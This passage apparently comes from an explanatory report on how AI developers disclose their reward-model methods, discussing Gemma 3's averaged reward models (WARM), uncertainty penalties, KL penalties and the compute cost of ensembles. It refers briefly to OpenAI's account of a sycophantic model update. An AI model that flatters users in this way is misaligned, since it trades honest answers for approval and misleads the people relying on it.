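These four models are a small and skewed sample. Three come from Google, and all four are openly released models, whose developers have more reason to explain their methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish far less about how they build the reward models behind their strongest systems. In its account of the sycophantic update, OpenAI named several reward signals but did not give their weights or describe how it combines them. Google DeepMind says it designed Gemma 3 together with its Gemini models, so Gemini's training may also use averaged reward models, though Google does not say so in the Gemma report.

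A laboratory that does not mention uncertainty penalties may never have tried them, may have tried them and found that a larger reward model did as well for the same money, or may use them and treat them as a trade secret. The second explanation is plausible because Eisenstein and colleagues found that one large reward model matched five smaller ones.

Even the Gemma 3 report omits the number of reward models that Google DeepMind averaged, the size of the KL penalty and the balance between the different rewards, and it describes its version of WARM only as "improved". A developer could average two or three separate groups of reward models and compare their scores. This would recover some of the disagreement that WARM discards, but would take two or three times as much compute as running one model. The report gives no sign that Google DeepMind did this, but it does not include enough detail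 to rule it out.
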